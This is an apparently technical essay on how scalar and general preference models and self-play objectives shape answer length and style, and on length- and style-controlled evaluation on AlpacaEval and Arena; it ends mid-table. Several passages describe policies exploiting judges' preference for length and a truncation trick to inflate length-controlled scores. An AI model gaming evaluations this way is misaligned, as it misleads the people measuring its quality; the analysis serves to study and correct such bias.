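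That calculation assumes each comparison involves only correctness or only length. When answers vary in both, the effect of length also depends on the opponent. Assume a Bradley-Terry score that adds 4.6 for correctness and 0.405 for length. While half of the opponent's answers are wrong, making a correct answer longer raises its win rate by about 5 percentage points, because a correct answer already beats a wrong one about 99% of the time. Once all the opponent's answers are correct, the same change raises the win rate by 10 points, although the score bonus for length is unchanged. If the opponent improves along with the policy, style can therefore matter more as errors disappear.

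*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the two objectives choose different policies even though the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Answer B beats A 90 percent of the time, C beats A 67 percent of the time, and B beats C 82 percent of the time. An unconstrained policy should always write B under either objective. But suppose the policy must write A exactly twice as often as B. The policy with the highest average score then writes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, because the average score counts B's large lead over A in full. Yet a policy that always writes C beats that mixture 50.5 percent of the time. A KL penalty can act as a softer version of this constraint, since it keeps the policy's proportions close to those of the reference policy.

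One of Azar and colleagues' illustrations is less convincing. In a simulation with four answers, DPO chose one that beat a single rival 99 percent of the time but lost to each of the other two 75 percent of the time. IPO chose an answer that beat every rival 75 percent of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99 percent win rate, but that choice has average log-odds of 0.60 across all four answers, below the 0.82 for IPO's choice. The 99 percent win rate would have to be above about 99.6 percent to reverse the order. Something else about the simulation, perhaps the sampling or the fitting, must have contributed.

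### Playing against itself

A fixed opponent becomes less informative as the policy improves, because the policy wins nearly every comparison. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that holds its own against any opponent:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another policy. In the example, the equilibrium is to write only long answers, since no opponent can beat that policy more than half the time.

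Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. At a beta of 0.1, the equilibrium policy writes long answers 73 percent of the time, the same share as against a fixed opponent, because with only two kinds of answer the gap between their win rates is 0.1 whatever mixture the opponent writes. With three or more kinds, the gaps can depend on the opponent, and if preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium may mix several styles.

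Algorithms approach the equilibrium in small steps, and they differ in how close they keep the policy to the reference policy. At each step, Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, mixes the current policy with the reference policy, measures every answer's win rate against the mixture, and then shifts the mixture toward the answers that win more often. In the example, the share of long answers settles at 73 percent, where this shift and the mixing with the reference policy cancel out.

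Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, drop the fixed reference. Their method, SPPO, starts each round from the policy that the previous round produced:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e$. Starting from an even split, the share of long answers reaches 73 percent after one round, 88 after two and 95 after three, and it keeps rising toward 100. The number of rounds therefore acts like a second beta, and it is hard to compare the style of two SPPO policies unless they were trained for the same number of rounds. *RSPO* (2026) restores an explicit penalty for moving away from a trusted reference model, and reports better and more diverse answers.

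Switching from a fixed opponent to self-play can take only a small change in practice. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that IPO becomes equivalent to Nash-MD when the current policy generates both answers in every comparison. The same loss can therefore be used to raise the win rate against old data or to seek an equilibrium, depending on where the answers come from.

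### From verdicts to rewards

Most reinforcement learning optimisers need one number for each answer. A scalar model outputs that number directly, but a pairwise model only compares two answers. Researchers usually solve this by sampling several answers to the same prompt, comparing them in pairs, and rewarding each answer with the average result of its comparisons. Wu and colleagues sample five answers per prompt in each round and compare them with PairRM, a small pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters.

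Suppose two of the five answers are long and three are short, and the model's probabilities are accurate. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a win rate of 0.5, each long answer has an average win rate of 0.56 and each short one 0.46. The gap is 0.1, the same as in the calculation for the whole policy.

The result changes if the model outputs only the winner. A judge that always picks the answer more likely to be preferred will choose the long answer every time. It will be right in 60 percent of cases, which is the highest accuracy possible here, but the optimiser will receive the same signal as if the preference were unanimous. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, and at a beta of 0.1 the optimal share of long answers rises from 73 percent to 99 percent. Style can therefore depend heavily on whether a pairwise judge outputs probabilities or only the winner, even when the judge has learned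 the same preferences.

*S-SPPO* (2026) describes a related fault in SPPO, where the judge confidently picks a winner between two answers that mean the same thing. Only wording, layout and chance can separate such answers, so a confident verdict rewards style or noise. The paper proposes forcing a tie between them.

Optimisers often rescale the rewards as well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common successor to PPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and the standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the group of five, each long answer gets +1.22 and each short one −0.82, whether the original gap was 0.1 or 0.405. If the answers differ only in length, a slight preference for length therefore has as much effect as a strong one. If they also differ in quality, the standard deviation is larger and length has less influence.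 This rescaling can hide the difference between probabilities and log-odds that the earlier calculations depend on.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so comparing every pair soon takes a lot of compute. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that need less. In a knockout tournament, the number of comparisons grows roughly as $n \log n$ for $n$ answers. A method called BRPO compares every answer with one reference answer from the group, so eight answers need seven comparisons instead of 28, though *IRPM* notes that any loss of performance has not been quantified. Nash-MD draws a rival answer from its blended policy and uses the probability of beating it, minus one half, as the reward. Subtracting one half makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

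Song and colleagues prefer to avoid the conversion. They warn that a judge may compare pairs accurately when developers evaluate it, yet yield poor rewards when they use it in training. Their method uses comparison data to train a generative judge that scores one answer at a time, so its scores are comparable across groups of answers.

### Form and objective are separate choices

Either kind of preference model works with either scale, although papers often introduce a new model and a new objective together. To use a Bradley-Terry model for a win rate, the developer averages its predicted probabilities over the group. To use GPM for a score, the developer averages its antisymmetric products, which are log-odds. Zhang and colleagues call this approach general preference optimisation (GPO). With a Bradley-Terry model, the GPO reward is an answer's score minus the group's average score.

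Zhang and colleagues trained policies with all four combinations of model (Bradley-Terry or GPM) and objective (SPPO or GPO), so one can change while the other stays fixed. But the two models can still push the policy by different amounts under the same objective, because GPM's unit-length vectors limit the size of the log-odds it can give on any one prompt, while Bradley-Terry scores have no such limit.

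Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a large language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF baseline 60 percent of the time. But the baseline used a scalar preference model and Nash-MD a pairwise one, so both the form of the preference model and the training objective had changed, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult. A comparison within their family of methods is cleaner because the preference model stayed the same. The policy trained by self-play beat the policy trained against the fixed starting model 79 percent of the time. They did not tune the settings for each method, which may account for part of that margin, but the result suggests that the objective alone can make a large difference.

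A theorem in the same paper shows that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons between answers drawn from some policy gives every answer the correct average win rate against that policy, even if the true preferences contain cycles. So if the objective is the win rate against that policy, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model and a perfectly fitted general model produce identical rewards, and therefore the same optimal policy. In that case, the form of the preference model can affect style only through imperfect fitting.

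The equivalence no longer holds once the opponent changes. Suppose readers have the cyclic taste in length described earlier (200 words over 100, 300 over 200, 100 over 300) and follow it 60 percent of the time, and the data contain the three lengths equally often. All three have an average win rate of 50 percent, so both kinds of model score them equally. If self-play then drifts toward 200 words, a general model starts to score 300 highest, while the Bradley-Terry model still scores all three the same. Refitting the Bradley-Terry model to fresh comparisons from the drifted policy would make it score 300 highest too.

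## Measuring quality apart from length and formatting

Researchers usually compare trained policies by win rate, but a raw win rate cannot show whether a policy's answers are better or only longer, because the judge may share the preference model's bias toward length. The effect can be large on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of a baseline. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so it scores 50 percent against itself. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's win rate to 64.3 percent by telling it to answer in as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9 percent by telling it to be concise.

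People also prefer longer answers, so it is hard to say how much of the automatic judges' preference for length is error. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, human annotators chose the longer answer 64 percent of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and automatic judges did so 59 to 79 percent of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2 percent of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the others only 65.7 percent of the time. AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first because the judge's preference resembled people's. It added a correction after use of the leaderboard showed that models could exploit that preference.

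### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

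Here $m$ is the policy, $b$ is the baseline, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers to prompt $x$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. This is a Bradley-Terry model of two language models, with extra terms for length and for the prompt.

The model term is the policy's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts follow length, and the tanh flattens for large differences, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ reflects how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients determine how much that difficulty affects the result. Without this term, if a policy happened to write its longest responses on the prompts where the baseline is weakest, its wins there would appear to come from length.

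The second step sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over the prompts:

$$\text{win rate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50 against itself, and swapping policy and baseline turns a score of 60 into 40. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged.

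Suppose all prompts are equally difficult, so the prompt term drops out. On half of them, the policy's answers are as long as the baseline's, and the policy wins 45 percent of the time. On the other half, its answers are 200 words longer, and it wins 64 percent of the time. The raw win rate is 54.5 percent, so the policy comes out ahead of the baseline.

The log-odds of a win are −0.20 at equal length and 0.58 with 200 extra words. The standard deviation of the length difference is 100 words, so the length feature is 0 on the first half and $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ on the second. The regression fits both halves exactly with a model term of −0.20 and a length coefficient of 0.78/0.96, or about 0.81. Setting the length term to zero leaves log-odds of −0.20 on every prompt, so the policy is now behind, with a length-controlled win rate of 45 percent.

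Corrections of this size occur in practice. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent after correction. Among the top 15 models, the three policies that fell furthest dropped eight places each. All three have PairRM, the small pairwise preference model that SPPO also uses, in their names, and their answers were 7 to 28 percent longer than the baseline's. This is weak evidence about functional form, because these policies also differed from the others in base model, data and optimiser. But some of GPM's wins over Bradley-Terry reverse under length control, so the choice of metric can determine which form looks better.

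The correction also made the benchmark harder to exploit. With the same requests for detail or brevity, the baseline model's score now ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent instead of 22.9 to 64.3. Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. (The project's documentation also gives 0.93 as the starting value, and papers such as *RainbowPO* (2024) repeat that figure.)

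This rise suggests that the uncorrected judge rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. It does not show that the corrected score measures quality free of length, because Arena's own ranking did not correct for length at the time. The rise is also uncertain, since a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07. The correlation is lower among models of similar quality. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, found a correlation of 0.919 for 20 leading models.

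### Style control on Arena and Arena-Hard

In August 2024, the group that ran Chatbot Arena extended the correction to formatting and applied it to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the leaderboard: answer length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

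where $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, $w_k$ is the feature's coefficient and $\beta_A$ is the model's style-controlled score. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative. Before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
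| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficients are in log-odds per unit of the normalised feature. A one-unit lead in length multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28, which raises a 50 percent chance of winning to 56 percent. A one-unit lead in lists raises it to less than 51 percent. But each coefficient depends on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient included part of the effect of length.

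The effect on a particular model depends on its style as well as on the coefficients. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, to 8th when they controlled for formatting alone, and to 10th when they controlled for both. With both controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

AlpacaEval's baseline and judge are now several generations old, but leaderboards still use the same kind of regression in 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The style-controlled version is the default view of the text leaderboard as of October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

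Arena has changed the regression's features as its data has changed. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the plain regression by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each of these biases.

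Arena-Hard combines features of both benchmarks. It has 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and a language model judges each answer against a baseline model's on a five-point scale. The judge compares each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 judgments per model, and a Bradley-Terry regression turns these into scores. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the benchmark's public code, now includes style control, and version 2 can correct for length alone. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, a September 2026 paper on training policies to write well without growing longer, used this option. Its method scored 20.4 on hard prompts before the correction and 17.3 after it, close to the 16.6 for a policy trained on quality alone.

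### Does the correction remove real quality?

The regression adjusts for extra length in the same way whether the added text is padding or an explanation that makes the answer useful. In the worked example, suppose the 200 extra words were a clear explanation that the readers wanted. The data would be the same, and the length-controlled win rate would still be 45 percent, even though the policy answers half the prompts better.

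*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly divides quality into desirability, which covers properties such as trustworthiness that do not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer, which does. Correcting for length tends to remove some of the information mass along with the padding. LMSYS acknowledge the same problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

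Dubois and colleagues reply that their method makes the simplifying assumption that the user wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. This is reasonable when developers are competing on a leaderboard that rewards verbosity, but less so when one policy has learned to explain more. A researcher comparing two forms of preference model should therefore report the raw and length-corrected win rates together with the average answer lengths. If the two trained policies write answers of similar length, the correction should matter much less.

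### When one policy is always longer

The worked example was easy because half the answers had equal lengths. Suppose instead that the policy's answers are 100 words longer on half the prompts, where it wins 60 percent of the time, and 300 words longer on the rest, where it wins 64 percent. No answers have equal lengths, so the length-controlled win rate depends on the curve that the regression assumes, and the data can't be used to check that assumption. The win rate is 46 percent with the tanh curve, which puts the policy behind, and 58 percent with a straight line, which puts it ahead.

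A different problem arises when a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's by a very consistent amount. If the difference averages about 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, the tanh feature is close to 1 on nearly every prompt. A constant advantage from length then can't be distinguished from one due to quality. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on the length coefficient, so the regression assigns most of this advantage to the model term. The correction can therefore be weakest for the policy whose answers have lengthened most.

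They chose that penalty to block a form of cheating. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters except those that already beat the baseline at a similar length. The model would then lose only on short answers, so the regression would predict that it wins at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7 percent but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9 percent. The penalty reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

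Arena's version depends less on any one model's answers, because it estimates a single length coefficient from all the votes. If a model's answers are always longer, its correction comes from votes on other models. This only works if voters value extra length about equally across models, which is doubtful when some models use the extra length for padding and others use it for explanation.

Both versions also assume that extra length either always helps or always hurts. This is false for the readers described earlier, who like answers of about 200 words best. The fitted coefficient could be near zero for them even though they care a great deal about length.

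### Traits outside the regression

A policy can still gain from any style feature that a correction omits, such as bold text when the correction covers only length, or tone when it covers length and bold text. In April 2025, Arena added to its correction the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model classified on a scale from very negative to very positive. The rankings moved again, so the first four features had evidently missed part of what voters responded to. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose.

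Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Correcting for the harsh tone in those chats would penalise a model for following instructions.

One response is to add more features, which the regression makes easy. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a term for the judge's bias toward models from its own family and estimated it at 0.411 for GPT-4, which would raise an even chance of winning to 60 percent. But every new style feature may also capture some of the effect of quality, and nobody has a complete list of the traits that sway a judge. Corrections for one judge may also not work for another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and a bias toward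 longer answers that varies between model families.

### Alternatives to the regression

The simplest alternative is to compare the policies on a length-matched subset, which keeps only the prompts where both answers have similar lengths. This avoids assuming a particular curve for how length affects preference. However, it may leave few prompts, or none if one policy's answers are always much longer, and the remaining prompts may be unusual, such as requests for a single fact.

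A length-balanced win rate keeps all the prompts and averages the win rate where the policy's answer was longer with the win rate where it was shorter. Dubois and colleagues found that it correlated with Arena at 0.95, but that cutting off bad answers raised it by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96, and cutting off bad answers raised that score by only 3.6 points. The regression had the highest correlation of the three, 0.98, but cutting off bad answers raised its score by 8.5 points.

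Another option is to state the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no natural length, so an evaluation should specify one. The paper also shows that the regression can still be manipulated: changing the length instructions moved a single policy's length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent. Stated limits make the comparison clearer, but a policy that writes 200 words on request may still write 600 when nobody sets a limit, so researchers studying style would need to measure its default length separately.

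Researchers can also test the judge directly by changing only an answer's style and checking whether the verdict changes. Or they can avoid judging style at all by using tasks with more objective scoring. *Style Outweighs Substance* did this with a large collection of benchmarks and found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Such benchmarks cannot replace preference judgments for open-ended questions, but they can show whether a gain in win rate came with any gain in substance.

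### Measures of hedging

None of these corrections covers hedging, and the usual measure, hedges per thousand words, can mislead when length changes. Suppose the reference policy writes 200 words with four hedges, and the trained policy writes 400 words with six. The rate falls from 20 per thousand to 15, although the answer contains more hedges. Reporting the count per answer alongside the rate avoids this confusion. The share of factual claims that are hedged is a better measure still, but someone has to identify the claims.

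Confidence ratings help researchers judge whether a hedge was justified, which is another thing they cannot learn from a word count. Raters read each factual claim and estimate how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 100 percent. They first practise on sentences with agreed values so that they use the scale the same way. Researchers then check whether the claims are true. If claims that sound 90 percent sure are true only 70 percent of the time, the policy is overconfident by 20 points. Preference training that strips hedges from doubtful claims widens this gap, while training that strips them from well-established claims can narrow it, even though the word count falls equally in both cases.

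Confidence ratings are expensive and only work for claims that someone can check. They miss general disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, because they aren't tied to a claim. Good average calibration can also hide unhelpful hedging. If a policy sounds 70 percent sure of everything and is right 70 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell which claims to doubt.

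### Measures of diversity

Distinct-n measures the diversity of a set of answers by dividing the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of n-word sequences. The answers "exercise helps your heart" and "exercise helps your mood" contain six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. The measure usually falls as answers get longer, because long texts reuse common phrases, so researchers should compare samples with the same number of words. Distinct-n also misses repetition in meaning, since ten paraphrases of one idea can score very well.

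Embedding spread measures differences in meaning instead. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the spread is the average distance between pairs. If nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth lies at distance $d$ from them, nine of the 45 pairs differ and the spread is $0.2d$. If the answers split evenly into two groups of identical answers a distance $d$ apart, 25 pairs differ and the spread is $0.56d$. This measure can miss changes in formatting, because a numbered list and a paragraph with the same content may have nearly the same vector. If a policy started writing every answer as a list, the spread might barely change.

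Entropy can measure variety of style directly if researchers first sort the answers into categories. When a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into category $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the earlier example with long and short answers, the reference policy produces each equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. At a beta of 0.1, the win-rate objective leads to 73 percent long answers and an entropy of 0.84 bits, while the score objective leads to 98 percent long answers and 0.14 bits. These values show how much of the original variety each policy kept, but they don't measure variation within a category.

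Entropy over next-token probabilities measures how uncertain the policy is about each token as it writes, and it requires no categories. But token entropy may stay high even when a policy always makes the same points in the same order, if it varies the wording. Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, so the comparison should use the same temperature for both policies.

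## Length under scalar and general preference models

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched comparison. They trained policies against both Bradley-Terry models and GPM and recorded the length of the policies' answers. All the preference models learned from the same roughly 80,000 comparisons, and each type was built on the same two base models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Every policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and went through three rounds of self-play. The training objective was either SPPO, which uses the probability that an answer beats the policy's other answers, or GPO, which uses the log-odds. This gives four pairs of policies, and the two policies in each pair differ only in whether they learned from Bradley-Terry or GPM.

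The table shows AlpacaEval results after the third round, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In each cell the Bradley-Terry figure comes first.

| Preference model size and objective | Mean answer length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 2,136 / 2,498 | 42.1 / 45.6 | 40.0 / 36.1 |
| 2B, GPO | 2,151 / 2,582 | 44.2 / 48.3 | 42.2 / 37.7 |
| 8B, SPPO | 1,948 / 2,385 | 40.9 / 41.6 | 42.6 / 39.5 |
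| 8B, GPO | 1,969 / 3,249 | 38.6 / 41.5 | 40.4 / 39.0 |

In every pair, the policy trained against GPM wrote longer answers and had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. With GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, the win rates followed the same pattern in all four pairs, although the length-controlled rates for the 8B models with GPO were almost tied, at 62.6 and 62.5 percent.

The reversal was less clear early in training. After one round, GPM still led on the length-controlled win rate in two of the four pairs according to GPT-4 Turbo, and in three according to GPT-4o-mini. The difference in length was also smaller then, averaging 142 units after the first round, 227 after the second and 628 after the third.

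The lengths Zhang and colleagues report are almost certainly in characters, though they label them as tokens. The untrained policy's answers averaged 1,959 units, which would be about 1,500 words if the units were tokens, a lot for an everyday question. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports AlpacaEval lengths in characters, and its figure for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 2,237. At roughly six characters per word, including the space, the untrained policy wrote about 330 words per answer, and GPM added about 100 words more than Bradley-Terry did.

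The Bradley-Terry policies' answers hardly grew longer. Policies trained against the 8B model ended at 1,948 and 1,969 characters, within 11 characters of where they began, while their raw win rates rose from 23 percent to 41 and 39 percent. By contrast, in the 2023 WebGPT experiment described earlier, PPO against a scalar model more than doubled the length of the answers. A scalar preference model can therefore improve a policy's win rate without lengthening its answers, at least with this data and these objectives.

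### Form and objective interact

Replacing Bradley-Terry with GPM added an average of 628 characters over the four pairs. Replacing SPPO with GPO added 864 characters with the larger GPM, but only 84 with the smaller GPM and 15 and 21 with the two Bradley-Terry models. The average increase of 246 for GPO is therefore misleading, because most of it comes from the larger GPM.

The policy that ended at 3,249 characters per answer had averaged 2,115 after two rounds. In the third and last round, its answers grew by more than half, while its raw win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge fell from 42.8 to 41.5 percent. Its grade on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10, fell from 8.13 to 7.54, below the untrained policy's 8.03. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, however, its win rate rose from 60.4 to 67.5 percent. This looks like over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits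 errors in the preference model. The matching Bradley-Terry policy also lost a little ground with GPT-4 Turbo in that round, but its answers grew by only 36 characters.

Without this pair, the average difference between the two forms is 410 characters, or about 70 words. This figure is a better estimate of GPM's typical effect on length in this experiment.

The same pair has the smallest gap in length-controlled win rate with both judges, even though it has by far the largest gap in length. The length correction may be at fault, since it becomes unreliable when nearly all of a policy's answers are long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this, and raises the concern about one of its own models, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters. The answers of the policy in Zhang and colleagues grew by 1,290 characters, so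 the policy's near tie with the Bradley-Terry policy is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

### Why did GPM lengthen the answers?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM's vectors help it recognise comprehensive answers, meaning ones that are helpful, detailed and well styled, and that such answers tend to be longer. They did not test this directly, and the MT-Bench grades give it little support. After three rounds, the GPM policy had the higher grade in only one of the four pairs, by 8.12 to 8.05. If its longer answers had covered more of what users wanted, they should have scored better, although MT-Bench is a small benchmark and most of the differences are slight.

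Another possibility is that GPM moved the policy further in each round. Its policies did have higher raw win rates from the start. But the first round with the 8B models suggests that the direction of movement differed too. In that round, answers became 219 and 257 characters shorter with the Bradley-Terry policies, and 98 and 109 characters shorter with the GPM policies. If GPM had only moved the policy further in the same direction, its answers should have shortened more.

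GPM policies also tended to write longer answers than Bradley-Terry policies with similar win rates. In three of the four pairs, the GPM policy's answers were longer after two rounds than the Bradley-Terry policy's were after three, even though its raw win rate was lower. With the 2B models and SPPO, for example, the GPM policy had a win rate of 40.8 percent and a length of 2,301 characters, compared with 42.1 percent and 2,136 characters for the Bradley-Terry policy. Faster training alone does not explain these figures well, although win rate is only a rough substitute for distance from the reference policy.

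The scale of the scores also cannot fully explain the added length, because SPPO converts every comparison to a probability between 0 and 1, whichever preference model supplies it, and GPM still added 362 and 437 characters under SPPO. A more confident preference model could still change the policy more, since a probability of 95 percent has more effect than one of 70 percent.

The reward scale is harder to determine under GPO. When Zhang and colleagues trained GPM, they divided its antisymmetric product by 0.1 before converting it to a probability, so a product of 1 corresponded to log-odds of 10. Their formula for the GPO reward omits this division. If the experiments followed the formula, GPM's rewards were a tenth of its log-odds, while the Bradley-Terry rewards were the full log-odds. At the same beta, the Bradley-Terry policies would then have tended to move more during training, unless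 GPM's scale gate compensated.

The experiment does least to rule out the explanation that GPM learned the data's preference for length better than Bradley-Terry did. General accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model learned that preference. GPM's lead on RewardBench was much smaller with the 8B base model than with the 2B one, while the difference in length under SPPO grew slightly. However, RewardBench doesn't measure a preference for length, and Zhang and colleagues did not test their preference models on answers that differ only in length. Such a test would take little compute because it needs no policy training.

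Even if GPM learned a stronger preference for long answers, its ability to represent cycles may not be the cause. GPM also has unit-length vectors, a scale gate and a rescaled loss, which the Bradley-Terry model lacks. Any of these could change how a preference model scores answers longer than those in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the extra length by changing the objective. In length-normalised GPO, the loss divides the change in an answer's log-probability by the answer's length. They trained policies for one round with the 2B preference models and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

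| Objective, after one round | Mean length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 1,929 / 2,102 | 49.9 / 57.1 | 53.2 / 55.7 |
| Length-normalised GPO | 1,951 / 2,112 | 43.4 / 48.3 | 45.5 / 45.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that normalisation can help, because the Bradley-Terry and GPM policies then have nearly equal length-controlled win rates. But the answers did not get shorter. GPM's were still 161 characters longer than Bradley-Terry's, compared with 173 before normalisation, and both policies' win rates fell, with or without length control.

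### How much could be noise?

Zhang and colleagues report a single run for each setting. They list the training settings for the preference models but not for the policies, so the strength of the KL penalty is unknown, and they do not report how far each policy moved from its starting point. The eight policies also learned from only four preference models, two of each form. If one GPM happened to learn an unusual preference for long responses, it would affect two of the four pairs.

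GPM's answers were longer in all twelve comparisons, which cover four pairs after each of three rounds. The comparisons are not independent, because each round continues from the one before.

Other papers give some idea of how much length varies when the form of the preference model stays the same. *RSPO* replicates SPPO with Mistral-7B and PairRM, the small pairwise model. Over three rounds, answers averaged 1,855, 2,019 and 2,163 characters in the original and 1,802, 1,909 and 2,051 in the replication. The largest difference is 112 characters, much less than the 362 to 437 that GPM added under SPPO.

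Two other runs differ by more. Wu and colleagues and the company Snorkel each trained Mistral-7B with three rounds of DPO, using PairRM as the preference model and prompts from UltraFeedback. Wu and colleagues' policy ended at 2,189 characters and Snorkel's at 2,736. Since the preference model and objective were the same, implementation details can evidently add more than 500 characters.

Two versions of Tsai and colleagues' training procedure produced policies that differed in length by more than any of Zhang and colleagues' pairs. One policy's responses were 3,786 characters long, with a length-controlled win rate of 45.3 percent, and the other's were 5,324 characters long, with a rate of 43.9 percent. The runs used different configurations, so the difference doesn't reflect chance alone, but it shows that policies of similar measured quality can differ this much in length.

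GPM's effect on length is therefore probably real for the preference models that Zhang and colleagues trained, since their runs presumably shared an implementation and the difference never changed direction. Whether a new pair of preference models would show an effect of the same size is much less certain. *RSPO* also describes policies trained against the 8B GPM, but it reports an improvement of only 0.44 points from using the larger preference model and gives no answer lengths, so it cannot confirm the result.

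### Length in other self-play methods

Self-play often makes answers longer, but the growth varies widely. The table shows the mean length of AlpacaEval answers, in characters, before training and after each of three rounds.

| Method and policy | Source of preferences | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B v0.2 | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
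| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B v0.2 | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
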